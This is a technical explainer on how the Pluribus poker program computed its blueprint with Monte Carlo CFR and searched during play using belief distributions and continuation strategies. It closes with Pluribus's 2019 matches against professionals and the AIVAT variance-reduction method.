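Brown and Sandholm formed the buckets with k-means clustering, which places a chosen number of centres among the data points, assigns each point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps. Here the points were card situations, described by features specific to poker. Pluribus also uses *potential-aware* buckets, which group hands by how they may develop as more cards appear, but it uses them in its search, not in its blueprint. *Domain-Independent Game Abstraction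 using Word Embedding Techniques* (Kim and Sandholm, 2026) lists Pluribus among the programs with potential-aware buckets.

The blueprint also does not record how a hand developed. It identifies a situation by the bets so far and the current bucket, so a hand that was strong from the start can share a bucket with one that became equally strong on the last card. *KrwEmd* (2025) reports better performance from a grouping method that keeps this history and uses the same number of buckets.

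### One iteration of Monte Carlo CFR

Like Libratus, Pluribus computed its blueprint with Monte Carlo CFR (MCCFR). Pluribus used a version called *external sampling*, which Lanctot, Waugh and colleagues introduced in 2009 in *Monte Carlo Sampling for Regret Minimization in Extensive Games*. This version tries all of one player's actions but randomly samples everything outside that player's control (hence "external"), namely the cards and the other players' actions.

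In each iteration, the program takes the six players in turn as the *traverser*, the player whose regrets it is about to update. It starts at the beginning of a hand and moves down the tree by these rules:

- When cards are due, it deals them at random.
- When an opponent acts, it calculates that opponent's current strategy by regret matching and draws one action from it.
- When the traverser acts, it calculates the current strategy in the same way, but then follows every available action in turn.
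- When the hand ends, it passes the traverser's payoff back up the tree.

At each of the traverser's decisions, the program averages the values returned for the actions, weighting each value by the action's current probability. It then subtracts this average from each action's value and adds the result to that action's regret.

Suppose the traverser has already put 100 dollars into the pot and now faces a raise. One visit changes the strategy as follows (the numbers are invented).

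| Action | Regret before | Probability | Value on this visit | Change | Regret after | Next probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold | 100 | 1/4 | −100 | −300 | −200 | 0 |
| Call | 300 | 3/4 | 300 | +100 | 400 | 1/2 |
| Raise | −50 | 0 | 650 | +450 | 400 | 1/2 |

The average value is 1/4 × (−100) + 3/4 × 300 = 200. The program explored raising even though its probability was zero, and raising did so well that the next strategy uses it half the time.

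On the next visit, the opponents may hold better cards. Suppose folding again loses 100 dollars, calling loses 300 and raising loses 900. The average is then −600, and the regrets change by +500, +300 and −300. The next strategy folds with probability 3/11, calls with 7/11 and raises with 1/11. One deal can therefore change the strategy substantially, and a sensible strategy emerges only over many visits.

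This method's random draws lead to likely situations more often than to unlikely ones, so it does not have to weight regrets by the probability of reaching a situation, as basic CFR does. Lanctot and colleagues prove that its regret updates match those of CFR on average, and that in two-player zero-sum games it needs only a constant factor more iterations than CFR. If both players make about the same number of decisions, each iteration visits roughly the square root of the number of states in the tree. In a seven-card version of Goofspiel, a full CFR iteration took 110 seconds and a sampled one took 0.15 seconds. The saving is especially useful with six players, since the program follows only one action at each decision by the other five.

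Researchers are still trying to reduce the noise from sampling. *Correlated Chance Sampling for Monte Carlo Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Li, Chen and Huang, 2026) replaces independent random deals with a sequence that spreads the deals at each point in the tree more evenly over the possible cards. This reduced final exploitability by 19 to 34 percent in very small poker games but made no clear difference in four endgames from Libratus's version of hold'em, so it is uncertain whether a blueprint as large as Pluribus's would benefit.

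### Giving early iterations less weight

Self-play starts with random actions, and the regrets from those first iterations can distort the strategy for a long time. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this in *Solving Imperfect-Information Games via Discounted Regret Minimization* (2018) with a choice between three actions worth 0, 1 and −1,000,000. In the first iteration, CFR gives each action a probability of 1/3, for an average payoff of about −333,333, so the first two actions get regrets of 333,333 and 333,334. Although the second action is better, the next strategy chooses between them almost evenly, and each iteration then changes their regrets by only about half a point. It takes 471,407 iterations before CFR always chooses the second action.

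*Linear CFR* gives iteration $t$ a weight of $t$, and it needs only 970 iterations in the same example. After 1,000 iterations, the first carries about 1/500,000 of the total weight instead of 1/1,000. Multiplying all accumulated regrets by $t/(t+1)$ after each iteration has the same effect, because it shrinks the old regrets relative to the new ones.

Pluribus applied this discount every ten minutes during the first 400 minutes of the run. After $T$ minutes, it multiplied the accumulated regrets and average strategies by

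$$d = \frac{T/10}{T/10 + 1}$$

The discount factor is 1/2 after ten minutes, 2/3 after twenty and 3/4 after thirty. After 400 minutes, regrets from the first ten minutes counted one fortieth as much as those from the last ten. Brown and Sandholm then stopped discounting, because the benefit no longer justified the time spent on the multiplications. Those 400 minutes were about 3.5 percent of the whole run.

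Pluribus's developers estimate that linear weighting made the computation converge about three times as fast. They base this on experiments with parts of two-player hold'em, where the gain was greatest when the pot was small compared with the players' stacks. In those situations, one bad action can lose a very large amount, as in the three-action example. Unsampled Linear CFR did poorly in Goofspiel, which probably has no mistakes that severe. Six-player hold'em also combines small pots with large stacks, so a large gain is plausible, but the factor of three is an extrapolation. CFR+, the variant used for Cepheus, was a poor alternative because its changes to CFR don't help when combined with sampling.

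### Skipping actions that have done very badly

Most of the actions the traverser tries are bad, and many stay bad for the whole run. After the first 200 minutes, Pluribus therefore ran 95 percent of iterations without trying actions whose regret was below −300,000,000. If the regrets are in dollars, an action that does 1,000 dollars worse than the average on each visit reaches that threshold after about 300,000 visits.

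In the remaining 5 percent of iterations, the program explored every action, so a skipped action could come back into use if it had improved. The program also never let a regret fall below −310,000,000, so that such an action could return sooner. This floor also kept regrets within the range of the four-byte integers that stored them.

Skipping, or *pruning*, predates Pluribus. Brown and Sandholm (2016), in *Reduced Space and Faster Convergence in Imperfect-Information Games via Regret-Based Pruning*, proved that in zero-sum games, one form of it eventually removes every action that is not part of a best response to some equilibrium. In their experiments, it also reduced memory use about tenfold. Libratus and Baby Tartanian8 used pruning too, but they decided separately for each action whether to skip it and could skip actions anywhere in the tree. Pluribus decided once per iteration whether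 to prune, which required fewer random numbers. It never skipped actions in the final betting round or actions that ended the hand at once, which take almost no time to check. Brown and Sandholm suspect that these changes made the computation about twice as fast. They did not measure the effect of each innovation on Pluribus's results, because poker involves so much luck that the experiments would have cost too much.

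Pruning also improves the card abstraction. In the second round, a bucket holds 6,434 situations on average, and its strategy is a compromise between all of them. Many come from starting hands that a good player would have folded. Without pruning, the traverser tries every action, including calls and raises that its strategy never makes, so it keeps taking those hands into the second round, where their results affect the bucket's strategy.

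Suppose that 4,000 of the 6,434 situations come from such hands and that all are equally likely. Without pruning, those 4,000 account for 62 percent of the traverser's visits to the bucket. If, in 95 percent of iterations, the program skips the calls and raises that lead to them, their share falls to about 8 percent. The bucket still has one strategy for all its hands, but that strategy now fits mainly the hands that a good player would bring into the round. This helps more in six-player poker than in two-player, because good players fold most of their hands early when they have five opponents.

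The final round gains nothing from this because no later buckets depend on it, which is one reason Brown and Sandholm left it out.

### Assembling the strategy from an average and snapshots

Programs for two-player poker normally play CFR's average strategy and discard the latest one, but there is no theoretical reason to prefer the average with six players. Gibson (2013), in *Regret Minimization in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, recommended using the latest strategy in games with more than two players. CFR never uses the average in its own calculations, so a program that drops it needs only half the memory. Gibson found that this produced an equally good strategy for three-player limit hold'em in a quarter of the time.

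Pluribus combined the two approaches. For the first betting round, it began recording an average strategy after 800 minutes, and this average became the blueprint for that round. For the later rounds, it saved the current strategy to disk every 200 minutes, also starting after 800 minutes, and Brown and Sandholm averaged these snapshots at the end. An eight-day run has time for roughly fifty snapshots. Using snapshots instead of a running average cut memory use by nearly half and reduced the computation in each iteration.

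The blueprint leaves out the first 800 minutes of training, when play was crudest. Facebook AI (2019), which developed Pluribus with Carnegie Mellon, reports that the program experimented in self-play with *limping*, or entering a hand by calling the big blind instead of raising. It gradually stopped limping from every position except the small blind, where a player has already put in half the amount needed to call. Human experts had reached the same conclusion.

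### What CFR guarantees with six players

With six players, CFR guarantees much less than a Nash equilibrium. Each player's average regret approaches zero, so over the whole run no player would have done noticeably better on average by using one fixed strategy against what the others did. Play with this property converges to a *coarse correlated equilibrium*, in which the players' choices can depend on each other, as if a coordinator were telling everyone what to do.

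An example from Gibson shows how weak this condition is. The first player chooses A, B or C, and the second chooses a or b. The table gives the first player's payoff, and the second player always gets zero.

| | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 2 |
| C | −1 | 1 |

C's payoff is always one less than B's, so choosing C is a mistake whatever the other player does. Suppose that half the games are A against a, a quarter are B against b, and a quarter are C against b. The first player averages 1.25, compared with 0.5 for choosing A every time and 1 for choosing B every time. The first player therefore has no regret, despite making a mistake in a quarter of the games.

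The result also depends on the two players' choices being linked. If each player keeps the same proportions but chooses independently, the first player's average falls from 1.25 to 0.5. A poker program trained by self-play has the same problem when it plays against opponents who have never trained with it.

CFR avoids some mistakes of this kind. Gibson proves that it eventually stops using actions that are *iteratively strictly dominated*. An action is strictly dominated if some alternative is better whatever the opponents do, and removing such actions can make others dominated in turn. The proof assumes that the opponents reach the decision often enough and that CFR rarely runs out of actions with positive regret. But the result rules out few actions in hold'em. *Successful Nash Equilibrium Agent for a 3-Player Imperfect-Information Game* (2018) points out that only a very small fraction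 of actions in the full game are dominated. Folding the best possible hand is one, but most decisions in poker are less clear.

CFR nonetheless had a good practical record with more than two players. Gibson had used it to build the program that won the three-player events of the 2012 Annual Computer Poker Competition. *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (MacQueen and Wright, 2023) offers a possible explanation. It considers games that nearly split into separate zero-sum contests, one for each pair of players. If every equilibrium of the whole game is also close to an equilibrium in each contest, a self-play strategy can do only a limited amount worse against new opponents than it did in training. Experiments with Leduc poker suggest that self-play settles on strategies for which this is approximately true. Leduc is far smaller than six-player hold'em,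 so the explanation remains tentative for Pluribus.

### Eight days, 144 dollars and a limit of 128 gigabytes

The blueprint took eight days to compute on one 64-core server without GPUs, using 12,400 core-hours. Brown and Sandholm estimate that the run would have cost about $144 at the cloud prices then charged for spare capacity. That estimate excludes the earlier versions of Pluribus they used to help choose the bet sizes.

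The run used less than 512 gigabytes of memory, probably mostly for regrets. If each of the 413.5 million action sequences needs one four-byte regret for each of 200 buckets, the table takes about 330 gigabytes. Reserving space for all 664.8 million sequences would have raised this to about 530 gigabytes, and also using eight-byte numbers would have doubled that.

Brown and Sandholm kept the blueprint this small because they wanted Pluribus to play on a machine with no more than 128 gigabytes of memory, although the training server had 3 terabytes. During play, the search needs a compressed copy of the blueprint to estimate what happens after the search stops. This copy stores one action for each situation, drawn in advance according to the blueprint's probabilities, instead of the probabilities themselves. The same situation rarely comes up twice, so Brown and Sandholm expected this to introduce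 little bias.

With more memory and computation, Brown and Sandholm could have produced a more detailed blueprint and improved Pluribus's play, but Pluribus would then have needed more memory or longer searches during play. They therefore chose the size of the abstraction to suit the search. For the same reason, they gave the blueprint its widest choice of bets and no card buckets in the first round, where Pluribus normally relies on it, and made it much coarser in the rounds where search replaces it.

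## Pluribus during play: searching with hidden cards and six players

Pluribus usually plays the first betting round from its blueprint, which is most detailed for that round. In every later round, it searches for a more detailed strategy that fits the cards on the table and the bets the players have made.

Brown and Sandholm also had Pluribus search in the first round when an opponent's raise differed by more than $100 from every size in the blueprint and no more than four players remained in the hand. Otherwise, Pluribus treats the raise as a nearby blueprint size, chosen partly at random, and plays on as if the opponent had chosen that size. For example, if the blueprint contained raises to $300, $700 and $1,500, Pluribus would treat a raise to $330 as a nearby size, but would search after a raise to $1,000 if no more than four players remained.

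### Beliefs about 1,326 hands

A Go program starts its search from the position on the board. Pluribus cannot see its opponents' cards, so it starts from the whole public state and assigns a probability to each game state in it.

A deck of 52 cards contains 52 × 51 / 2 = 1,326 different pairs. For each player, including itself, Pluribus keeps a belief distribution over these pairs. It describes what an outside observer, who sees the bets and the shared cards but no private ones, should think that player holds. Every pair starts at 1/1,326, and the players' actions then change the probabilities by Bayes' rule:

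$$P(\text{hand} \mid \text{action}) = \frac{P(\text{hand})\;\sigma(\text{action} \mid \text{hand})}{\sum_{\text{hand}'} P(\text{hand}')\;\sigma(\text{action} \mid \text{hand}')}$$

Here $\sigma(\text{action} \mid \text{hand})$ is the probability that the player takes this action with this hand. Suppose a player raises, and the strategy $\sigma$ divides the hands into the groups below (the numbers are invented).

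| Hands | Number of pairs | Chance of raising | Share before the raise | Share after the raise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 66 | 100% | 5.0% | 42.9% |
| Middling | 260 | 30% | 19.6% | 50.6% |
| Weak | 1,000 | 1% | 75.4% | 6.5% |

Weighting each pair by the probability that $\sigma$ raises with it gives a total of 66 × 1 + 260 × 0.3 + 1,000 × 0.01 = 154. Dividing by this total increases the probability of each strong pair from 1/1,326 to 1/154, or about ninefold. A pair with which $\sigma$ never raises would drop to zero probability and stay there. When the first three shared cards appear, every pair that contains one of them also becomes impossible, which leaves 1,176 pairs.

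Keeping a separate table for each player saves a lot of space. Just after those three cards are dealt, two players' hands can combine in about 1.3 million ways and three players' hands in about 1.3 billion, but each table still has only 1,326 entries.

Bayes' rule requires the strategy that the player actually used, which Pluribus doesn't have, so it assumes that each opponent followed the strategy it computed for that seat. That strategy is the blueprint until the first search of the hand, and the result of the latest search after that. If the player in the example actually raises with 20 percent of weak hands, those hands make up 58 percent of the raises, not 6.5 percent. Pluribus would keep making this mistake against that player because it does not adapt to its opponents' habits.

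### A strategy for hands it does not hold

Pluribus needs a belief distribution for its own seat, even though it has access to its own cards, because the value of a bet depends on which other hands it would bet with. Brown and Sandholm give the example of a player with the best possible hand. If the player bets only with that hand, the opponents should always fold when the player bets. In the two-card game, Alice likewise earns more with her Kings because she also bets some of her Queens.

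Pluribus therefore solves the subgame for every hand it could hold, weighting each by its probability in the table. It looks up the hand it was dealt only after solving, then picks an action at random according to the probabilities for that hand.

A search that considered only the real hand would also treat the opponents as if they could see it. *Look-ahead Search on Top of Policy Networks in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubíček, Burch and Lisý, 2023) shows this effect in a small game of Battleships. Each player has one damaged ship left, and the earlier shots leave two possible places for it. The player to move needs at least three turns to win. If the search includes only the true position of that player's ship, the simulated opponent knows where to shoot and wins in two turns. Every move then looks equally bad, so the player may as well shoot at random. In the real game, the opponent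 has to guess, so the player has a good chance of winning. The search finds this only if it starts from all four combinations of ship positions, including those the player knows to be false.

### Why a leaf has no fixed value

Early in a hand, the search has to stop before the end of the game, so it needs values for the leaf nodes. Brown and Sandholm use Rock-Paper-Scissors to show why a single value per leaf, which is enough in chess or Go, fails when information is hidden.

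Suppose Player 1 secretly chooses Rock, Paper or Scissors, and then Player 2 chooses. Player 1 searches one move ahead, so the search tree has three leaves, one for each choice. At equilibrium, Player 2 plays each gesture a third of the time, so all of Player 1's choices earn zero on average and all three leaves get the value zero. Every strategy for Player 1 then scores the same, and the search may return "always play Rock", which loses every game if Player 2 switches to Paper.

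The leaf values are correct for the equilibrium, but they are calculated as if Player 2 will keep playing the equilibrium strategy whatever Player 1 does. If Player 1 always plays Rock, Player 2 can switch to Paper, and the true value of the leaf after Rock falls from 0 to −1. A leaf's value therefore depends on how often Player 1 chooses each gesture, including the gestures that lead to other leaves.

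*Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Sandholm and Amos, 2018) describes a variant in which the stakes double whenever either player chooses Scissors. The equilibrium becomes 40 percent Rock, 40 percent Paper and 20 percent Scissors, but the three leaves are still worth zero at equilibrium. The search therefore solves the same small game as before and cannot determine that it should play Scissors half as often as Rock or Paper. Playing each gesture a third of the time, which was right in the original game, now loses an average of a third of a point per game to an opponent who always plays Rock.

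DeepStack avoided the problem by making the value of a leaf depend on both players' beliefs, which its networks took as input. Libratus avoided it by searching only when it could search to the end of the hand. With six players, both solutions require a very large amount of computation.

### Four continuation strategies

When Pluribus's search reaches a leaf, each player still in the hand chooses one of four *continuation strategies* for the rest of the game, or a mixture of them. One is the blueprint, and the other three are versions of it that lean towards folding, calling or raising, one each. To make these versions, Pluribus multiplies the probability of the favoured action by 5 at every decision and rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1.

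If the blueprint folds with probability 0.2, calls with 0.5 and raises with 0.3, the folding version multiplies the first number by 5, giving 1.0, 0.5 and 0.3. These add up to 1.8, so dividing each by 1.8 gives probabilities of about 0.56 for folding, 0.28 for calling and 0.17 for raising.

| Continuation strategy | Fold | Call | Raise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Biased towards folding | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
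| Biased towards calling | 0.07 | 0.83 | 0.10 |
| Biased towards raising | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.68 |

Brown and colleagues point out that these changes would not reduce a player's expected winnings against an equilibrium opponent in a two-player zero-sum game. A player at equilibrium mixes several actions only if they are equally good, so taking one of them more often does no harm. The biased versions are therefore sensible strategies that an opponent might adopt. The multiplication cannot add new actions, because an action that the blueprint never takes still has a probability of zero.

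The same kind of bias is enough to fix the search in ordinary Rock-Paper-Scissors. At the leaves, Player 2 chooses between the equilibrium strategy and three versions of it, each with the probability of a different gesture multiplied by 5.

| Player 2's continuation strategy | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Player 1's average with "always Rock" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
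| Biased towards Rock | 5/7 | 1/7 | 1/7 | 0 |
| Biased towards Paper | 1/7 | 5/7 | 1/7 | −4/7 |
| Biased towards Scissors | 1/7 | 1/7 | 5/7 | +4/7 |

Player 2 would answer "always Rock" with the version that favours Paper, so the search now calculates that "always Rock" loses Player 1 an average of 4/7 of a point per game. Any other uneven mixture also loses to one of the biased versions. Player 1 can guarantee an average of zero only by playing each gesture a third of the time, so the search finds the equilibrium without looking further ahead.

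This works only if Player 2 has to choose without knowing which leaf the game has reached. Otherwise, Player 2 could see Player 1's gesture and pick the best answer to it. In Pluribus, a player must make the same choice at all leaves in the same information set, and no player sees what the others have chosen. The search treats the choice as one more action in the game and finds its probabilities with CFR, as it does for folding, calling and raising.

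If three players remain in the hand and each choose one of four strategies at a leaf, there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible combinations. To estimate the value of a combination, Pluribus simulates the rest of the hand with the chosen strategies, much as AlphaGo used rollouts. If the opponents have made bets that the blueprint lacks, the leaf may not exist in the blueprint, and Pluribus starts the simulation from the nearest one that does.

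Four strategies allow a lot of variety because a player can choose a different one at each information set. Brown and colleagues calculate that an opponent with ten continuation strategies and 100 information sets at the leaves has 10<sup>100</sup> combinations to choose from. With four strategies, there are still about 10<sup>60</sup>. Accounts of Pluribus differ on the number of strategies. Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon and Facebook AI Beats Professionals in Six-Player Poker* (2019) gives five, while Brown and Sandholm's paper and its supplement both give four.

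### Modicum: only the opponent chooses

Brown and Sandholm took the idea from Modicum, a program for two-player no-limit hold'em that they built with Brandon Amos in 2018. In Modicum, only the opponent chose a continuation strategy at the leaves, while the searching player had to follow the blueprint.

Brown and colleagues prove that in a two-player zero-sum game, this can give an exact solution, meaning one that is part of an equilibrium for the whole game. For this to hold, the opponent must be able to choose any strategy for the rest of the game, and the searching player must follow an equilibrium outside the subgame. A search that begins partway through the game also needs the equilibrium value of each of the opponent's hands. Modicum uses the blueprint in place of the unknown equilibrium and gives the opponent at most ten strategies to choose from.

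For leaves at the end of the first round, Modicum used ten continuation strategies generated by self-play. The round was first solved with the blueprint as the opponent's only option. An approximate best response to that solution was then added to the opponent's options and the round was solved again, and this was repeated until there were ten. For the second round, Modicum used the blueprint and three versions of it biased by a factor of 10, where Pluribus used 5. From the third round onwards, it searched to the end of the hand.

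Letting only one side choose its continuation strategy makes the search too cautious. Suppose each player has two such strategies at a single leaf, and the searching player's winnings in chips are as follows (these numbers are also invented).

| | Opponent keeps to the blueprint | Opponent switches |
|---|---|---|
| Searcher keeps to the blueprint | 10 | −30 |
| Searcher switches | −20 | 20 |

If the searching player must follow the blueprint, the opponent switches strategies, and the leaf is worth −30. If both can choose, each should mix the two strategies, and the leaf is worth −5. The first method would therefore make the program avoid a situation that is only slightly bad. Modicum's designers tried to correct for this by lowering the value of the opponent's extra strategies. For Pluribus, Brown and Sandholm instead let every player choose, which they found simpler and more effective.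 This method is also theoretically sound in two-player zero-sum games.

Milec, Kovařík and Lisý (2025), in *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit*, call such leaves "matrix-valued states", because with two players each leaf holds a table of results like the one above. They also use the tables to exploit weak opponents. A program with a model of such an opponent can put the model in place of the opponent's options and take advantage of mistakes that the opponent will make only past the point where the search stops. In poker and Battleships, this more than doubled the winnings against opponents who made such mistakes.

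### What continuation strategies save

Continuation strategies take much less computation to use than DeepStack's values. DeepStack's networks took as input the probability of every hand for both players, more than 2,000 numbers, and returned more than 1,000 values. The program also had to evaluate every leaf again in each iteration of CFR, about 500 times per search with the best algorithms for poker. Monte Carlo CFR may change the strategy millions of times in one search, too many to evaluate the leaves again after each change.

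With continuation strategies, the values at a leaf do not depend on the beliefs, so the search needs to evaluate each leaf only once. Brown and colleagues also trained a small network for Modicum that took 34 numbers as input and returned four, one for each of the opponent's strategies.

Modicum's preparation also took less computation, at less than 1,000 core-hours compared with more than a million for DeepStack. DeepStack's networks had to learn the results of equilibrium play for any beliefs, while Modicum needed only the results of good replies to one fixed strategy. In a large game, computing an equilibrium takes roughly a thousand times as much work as computing a best response.

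However, the method depends on a blueprint already close to an equilibrium. DeepStack's values do not tie the program to one strategy for the rest of the game, and they may suit a program that is still learning and has no good blueprint yet. Adding continuation strategies also makes each search longer, whereas a network can be made more accurate without lengthening the search.

Kubíček and colleagues, who designed the Battleships experiment, later combined continuation strategies with a trained policy network instead of a blueprint. They changed the network's policy in several ways, for example by making it play low cards more often when it was ahead, and trained a second network to estimate the results. This let them add search to a program that had learned without it.

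### Where each search stops

Pluribus uses continuation strategies only in its early searches. Later in the hand, the remaining game is short enough to search to the end.

| Betting round | Players in the hand | Where the search stops |
|---|---|---|
| First | Four or fewer | Start of the second round |
| Second | Three or more at the start of the round | Start of the third round, or just after the second raise if that comes first |
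| Second | Two at the start of the round | End of the hand |
| Third and fourth | Any number | End of the hand |

The search treats every hand separately in the current betting round and groups hands into buckets only in later rounds. It uses 500 buckets for each later round, compared with 200 in the blueprint. Brown and Sandholm also computed separate buckets for each possible combination of the first three shared cards, so the search's buckets fit the cards on the table much more closely than the blueprint's.

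The search considers only one to six raise sizes at each decision, and usually no more than five. A searched subgame contains between 100 and 2,000 sequences of player actions, while the blueprint's abstraction contains 664,845,654, over 300,000 times as many as even the largest subgame. Because the search covers so few sequences, Pluribus can look at the cards in much more detail.

### One betting round, step by step

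Suppose three players, one of them Pluribus, have each put 200 dollars into the pot when the second round begins. Pluribus updates its probabilities for all three players' hands and makes the new public state the root of the subgame. Before anyone acts, it searches the subgame to compute a strategy for every player at every decision. In this example, the subgame allows bets of half the pot, the whole pot and everything a player has left.

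The first opponent checks, meaning they stay in without betting. This action is already in the subgame, so Pluribus can use the strategy it has. It looks up its actual hand there and draws an action, in this case a bet of $300.

The second opponent now raises to 1,000 dollars, which is not in the subgame. Pluribus adds this raise as a legal action and searches again from the beginning of the round, whereas earlier programs would have started from the raise. The new solution may therefore change the first opponent's strategy for checking and the second opponent's strategy for raising.

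When Pluribus searches again, it keeps the old solution's probabilities fixed at the decision where it bet 300 dollars, but only for the hand it actually holds. Brown and Sandholm illustrate the problem this prevents with two actions, A and B, that lead to identical situations. The first search might always choose A, and the second might just as reasonably always choose B. If Pluribus has already played A, the second solution treats its position as one that never occurs, and its strategy from there on may be nonsense.

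Pluribus leaves the opponents' action probabilities from before the raise free to change, along with its own for hands it might have held but doesn't. Freezing them all would lock in its first estimate of how the opponents were playing. Once the betting ends and the next shared card appears, Pluribus uses the latest solution to update the probabilities of each player's possible hands. It then moves the root of the search to the start of the third round, and the second-round strategies stay fixed from then on.

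For large subgames and early rounds, the search uses the same kind of Monte Carlo CFR that computed the blueprint. Otherwise, it uses a version of CFR that samples only the shared cards. In both cases, Pluribus plays the strategy from the final iteration, although in theory CFR should use the average over iterations. The average can still give a small probability to poor actions tried early on, which the final strategy is more likely to have dropped. Playing the final strategy could make Pluribus more exploitable, but Brown and Sandholm judged it too unpredictable for an opponent to exploit in practice. Pluribus still uses the average to update its beliefs.

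### Why Brown and Sandholm chose unsafe search

Pluribus's search is unsafe, so an opponent who departs from the strategy the search assumes may be able to exploit Pluribus, as Alice could in Coin Toss.

Brown and Sandholm accepted the risk because careful unsafe search usually won more in direct matches than safe search and was about four times as fast. Safe search has to account for every hand an opponent might hold, whereas unsafe search can ignore any hand with zero probability. With six players, only a small fraction of hands is left by the time Pluribus searches.

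Restarting from the beginning of the round was meant to limit the danger. The search works out the strategy for that round again, so an opponent who departs from the expected strategy within the round can't mislead it as easily. Each round after the first also begins with new shared cards, and Brown and Sandholm cite their earlier two-player experiments as evidence that unsafe search is typically hard to exploit when it starts there. But unsafe search also started just after shared cards appeared in the test where it made a good blueprint almost ten times as exploitable.

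The case for unsafe search in two-player games has since weakened, because the re-solving method that Kubíček and colleagues published in 2026 performed about as well in small games and kept its guarantee. With six players, Brown and Sandholm had no guarantee to give up. The proofs for safe search rely on one player's gain being the other's loss, but with three players, a change in one player's strategy can move money between the other two.

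*Safe Subgame Resolving in Multiplayer Games* (Li and Huang, 2026) gives a simple example with three players who all earn zero at first. The searching player then changes strategy in a way that moves one chip from the second player to the third, while still earning zero itself. The second player can now avoid the loss by changing strategy too, and the searching player then loses a chip instead. Checking how much the second player could win would not have revealed the problem, because that player can do no better than before.

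Li and Huang measured how often search causes this kind of harm in Leduc hold'em and Kuhn poker, small poker games in which each player gets a single card. They calculated the most that any one player could gain by changing strategy alone, and counted a search as harmful if it raised that amount by more than 0.02 antes (an ante is the forced bet that each player makes).

| Search method | Kuhn, three players | Leduc, three players | Kuhn, six players |
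|---|---|---|---|
| Best response to the blueprint | 80% | 12% | 100% |
| Standard re-solving | 29% | 2% | 36% |
| Re-solving with Pluribus-style beliefs | 20% | 2% | 36% |

Pluribus used none of these methods. The last is closest in how it weights the possible hands, but it lets opponents take the blueprint's value, which Pluribus's search does not. The results show that search with several players can easily do harm in this sense, but not how often Pluribus's own searches did.

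Li and Huang also propose a check to run after each search. It computes an upper limit on the harm the search could do, based on the solver's error, the winnings the blueprint left unclaimed, and the gains opponents could make inside the subgame. A further term covers changes in the players' total winnings, and is zero in poker unless the house takes a fee. If the limit is too high, the program keeps the blueprint. In the tests, the check rejected every harmful result and accepted 86 percent of the standard re-solving results in Leduc, but only 41 percent in three-player Kuhn.

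The check works only when the search runs to the end of the game. In Pluribus, it would cover searches in the third and fourth rounds but not those that stop at continuation strategies, and Li and Huang name this limitation as the main open problem. Speed is another obstacle. Even in six-player Kuhn poker, which uses only seven cards, a typical re-solving search took 170 minutes, although the check itself added only 27 seconds.

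### Two processors and 128 gigabytes

Pluribus played on one machine with two 14-core processors, 128 gigabytes of memory and no GPUs. A single search took between 1 and 33 seconds. When six copies of the program played each other, a hand took 20 seconds on average, about half the time professionals usually take. The average is probably this low because many hands end in the first round, where Pluribus seldom searches.

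Carnegie Mellon University reports that Pluribus used 28 cores during play against five opponents, while Libratus used 1,400 against one. Brown and Sandholm call stopping the search early the most important improvement behind six-player play. They estimate that it cut computation and memory by a factor of at least 100,000. Without it, a useful search in the second round would probably have been infeasible with more than three players. Facebook AI says the earlier methods could not have handled six-player poker even with 10,000 times as much computing power.

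Brown and Sandholm also compare Pluribus with AlphaGo, but for the match against Lee Sedol they list the hardware of the largest system in DeepMind's 2016 tests, not of the version that played him. Both versions used far more hardware during play than Pluribus did.

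## How much of Pluribus's strength came from search

Pluribus beat professional players in two matches in 2019, but it used both its blueprint and search throughout, so the results measure only the strength of the whole program. The best evidence on what search added comes from other programs, which their designers tested with and without search.

### Two matches of 10,000 hands

In the first match, one copy of Pluribus played five professionals at a time for 12 days. Brown and Sandholm drew the opponents from a pool of 13 players, each of whom had won more than a million dollars at poker. The pool included all four specialists who had lost to Libratus. Each player kept the same alias throughout so that the others could learn their habits, and the players knew which seat was Pluribus's. They had no time limit and usually played four tables at once, for a total of about 180 hands per hour.

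The players shared 50,000 dollars. A player whose luck-adjusted result was $X$ mbb/game received $1 + 0.005X$ dollars per hand, with $X$ limited to between $-120$ and $120$, so the pay ranged from 0.40 to 1.60 dollars per hand.

In the second match, one professional at a time played against five copies of Pluribus. Chris Ferguson, who won the World Series of Poker Main Event in 2000, and Darren Elias, who holds four World Poker Tour titles, each played 5,000 hands from home. Each received $2,000, and the one who did better received another $2,000. The copies could not collude against the human because Pluribus has no information about who its opponents are and never adapts to them.

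| Match | Pluribus's win rate (mbb/game) | Standard error | One-tailed p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five professionals, one Pluribus | 47.7 | 25.0 | 0.028 |
| One professional, five copies of Pluribus | 32.7 | 14.9 | 0.014 |
| Elias's half of the second match | 40.2 | 21.9 | 0.033 |
| Ferguson's half of the second match | 25.2 | 20.2 | 0.106 |

The p-value is the chance of a result at least this good if Pluribus were only breaking even. With a $100 big blind, 47.7 mbb/game is $4.77 per hand, which Brown and Sandholm consider a very high win rate against players of this standard. They suggest that Ferguson may have lost less than Elias because of luck, skill, or a tendency to fold in difficult situations he didn't recognise.

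The first match was the harder test of Pluribus's method. The blueprint came from self-play, and in the second match five of the six seats held the kind of opponent that Pluribus had trained against. In the first match, Pluribus had not trained against any of its opponents, and no theorem guarantees that a strategy learned through self-play will do well against unfamiliar opponents in a game with more than two players.

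### How AIVAT reduces luck

Luck can easily outweigh skill over 10,000 hands. The players in the first match played 13 more hands than planned, and Brown and Sandholm left these out of the analysis. Including them would have raised Pluribus's average from 47.7 to 50.9 mbb/game.

Even that jump is smaller than it could have been, because the scores in both matches are adjusted by AIVAT, the method that DeepStack's team had also used. AIVAT works on every random event whose probabilities are known, which means the deal of the cards and Pluribus's own random choice of actions. At each such point $h$, it replaces the score from the rest of the hand with

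$$\hat{v}(h) = \hat{v}(h,a^*) - \tilde{v}(h,a^*) + \sum_a \sigma(h,a)\,\tilde{v}(h,a)$$

Here $a^*$ is the card dealt or action taken, $\hat{v}(h,a^*)$ is the score that followed, $\sigma(h,a)$ is the probability of each possible card or action $a$, and $\tilde{v}(h,a)$ is an estimate of its value to Pluribus.

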